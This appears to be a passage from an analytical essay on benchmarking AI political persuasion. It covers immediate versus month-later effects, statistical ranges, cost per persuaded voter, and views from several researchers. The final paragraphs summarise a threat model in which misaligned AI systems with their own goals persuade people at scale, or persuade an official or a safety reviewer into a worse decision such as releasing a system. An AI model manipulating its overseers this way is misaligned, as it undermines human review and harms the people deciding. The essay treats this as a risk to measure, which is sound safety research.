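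Academic tests can have the same gap. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants, but measured opinions only immediately afterwards. In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants access to lower college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, did measure whether the effects lasted.

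Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarizes that report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. The report finds that AI-generated content can measurably change beliefs in experiments, and that models built with more computing power change them more often. It finds little real-world evidence so far of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale. These findings don't show how long the changes in belief last.

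### What an immediate test can support

Testing people right after a conversation gives a range for its effect on decisions they make immediately. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the standard error for AI was 0.9 points, so the range is about 18.5 to 22.1 points. The upper end is a reasonable ceiling for short-lived influence by those models, on that question and with similar people, though better instructions or further training could raise it.

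The immediate effect of a conversation is usually a ceiling for its later effect, because effects rarely grow. Suppose a framework set its threshold at 10 points after a month. A system with an immediate effect of 6 points would very probably stay below the threshold after one conversation. If the immediate effect were 20 points, an immediate test could not show whether the system would meet the threshold, because anything from 0 to 20 points might remain after a month.

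The ceiling does not apply to repeated conversations. In the earlier example of monthly contact, an effect of 10 points per conversation built up to 16 points. A small immediate effect therefore does not prove that a system people use every day is safe.

An immediate test also can't establish which system has the most lasting influence. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. If 30% of Claude's effect and 36% of Grok's remained after a month, both effects would be about 6.7 points. AI's lead over the campaign video would disappear if the share of the video's effect that remained were one and a half times AI's.

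A follow-up after a month could answer part of this at a realistic cost. If 39% of the average AI effect remained, or about 8 points, an experiment of this size could easily detect it even if a third of the participants did not return. The difference between Claude and Grok would shrink to about 1.4 points, probably too small to detect.

### Whether the effect matters outside experiments

Researchers and commentators disagree about what these abilities mean in practice. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the communication researcher Felix Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli's argument that superhuman persuasion should already be visible is another reason to doubt how much these abilities matter in practice.

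Costs partly support the sceptics. Simon cites an earlier estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but it makes AI at most about twice as cost-effective. If these figures refer to immediate effects and 39% of the effect remains after a month, the cost per voter still persuaded at that point is $123 to $192.

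Hackenburg and colleagues also expect barriers, although they found AI more persuasive than experts. Conversations in their experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to an unsolicited political message. Platforms may also restrict which accounts can contact people. But labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier research.

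Others consider the same results a reason to act now. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) responds to the finding that AI can out-persuade experts. He argues that society has to choose what to do with the technology, and that failing to choose is also a choice. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which develops some of the most persuasive models in these tests.

The stronger warnings are about AI systems with their own goals. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system could target a person and their allies, constituents and social media. People might be unable to avoid it, and the truth would not necessarily win if the system also controlled most of the information they saw. Attention would then no longer be scarce, and constant contact could make up for the fading effects of persuasion.

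No experiment so far has tested what would happen if AI systems supplied most of what people read. In the closest one, Kalla's eight-week test, a covertly persuasive chatbot had little effect, but participants could still get information from other sources.

The lack of visible effects on elections matters mainly for mass persuasion, which has to reach many people and, unless they decide at once, has to last. Persuading one official to approve a payment or one reviewer to release a system requires neither. Results from paid survey participants are a poor guide to how often that would work, because an official may be more careful and can ask colleagues for advice. A direct test would give trained reviewers a realistic decision and measure how often an AI system persuades them to make a worse one.
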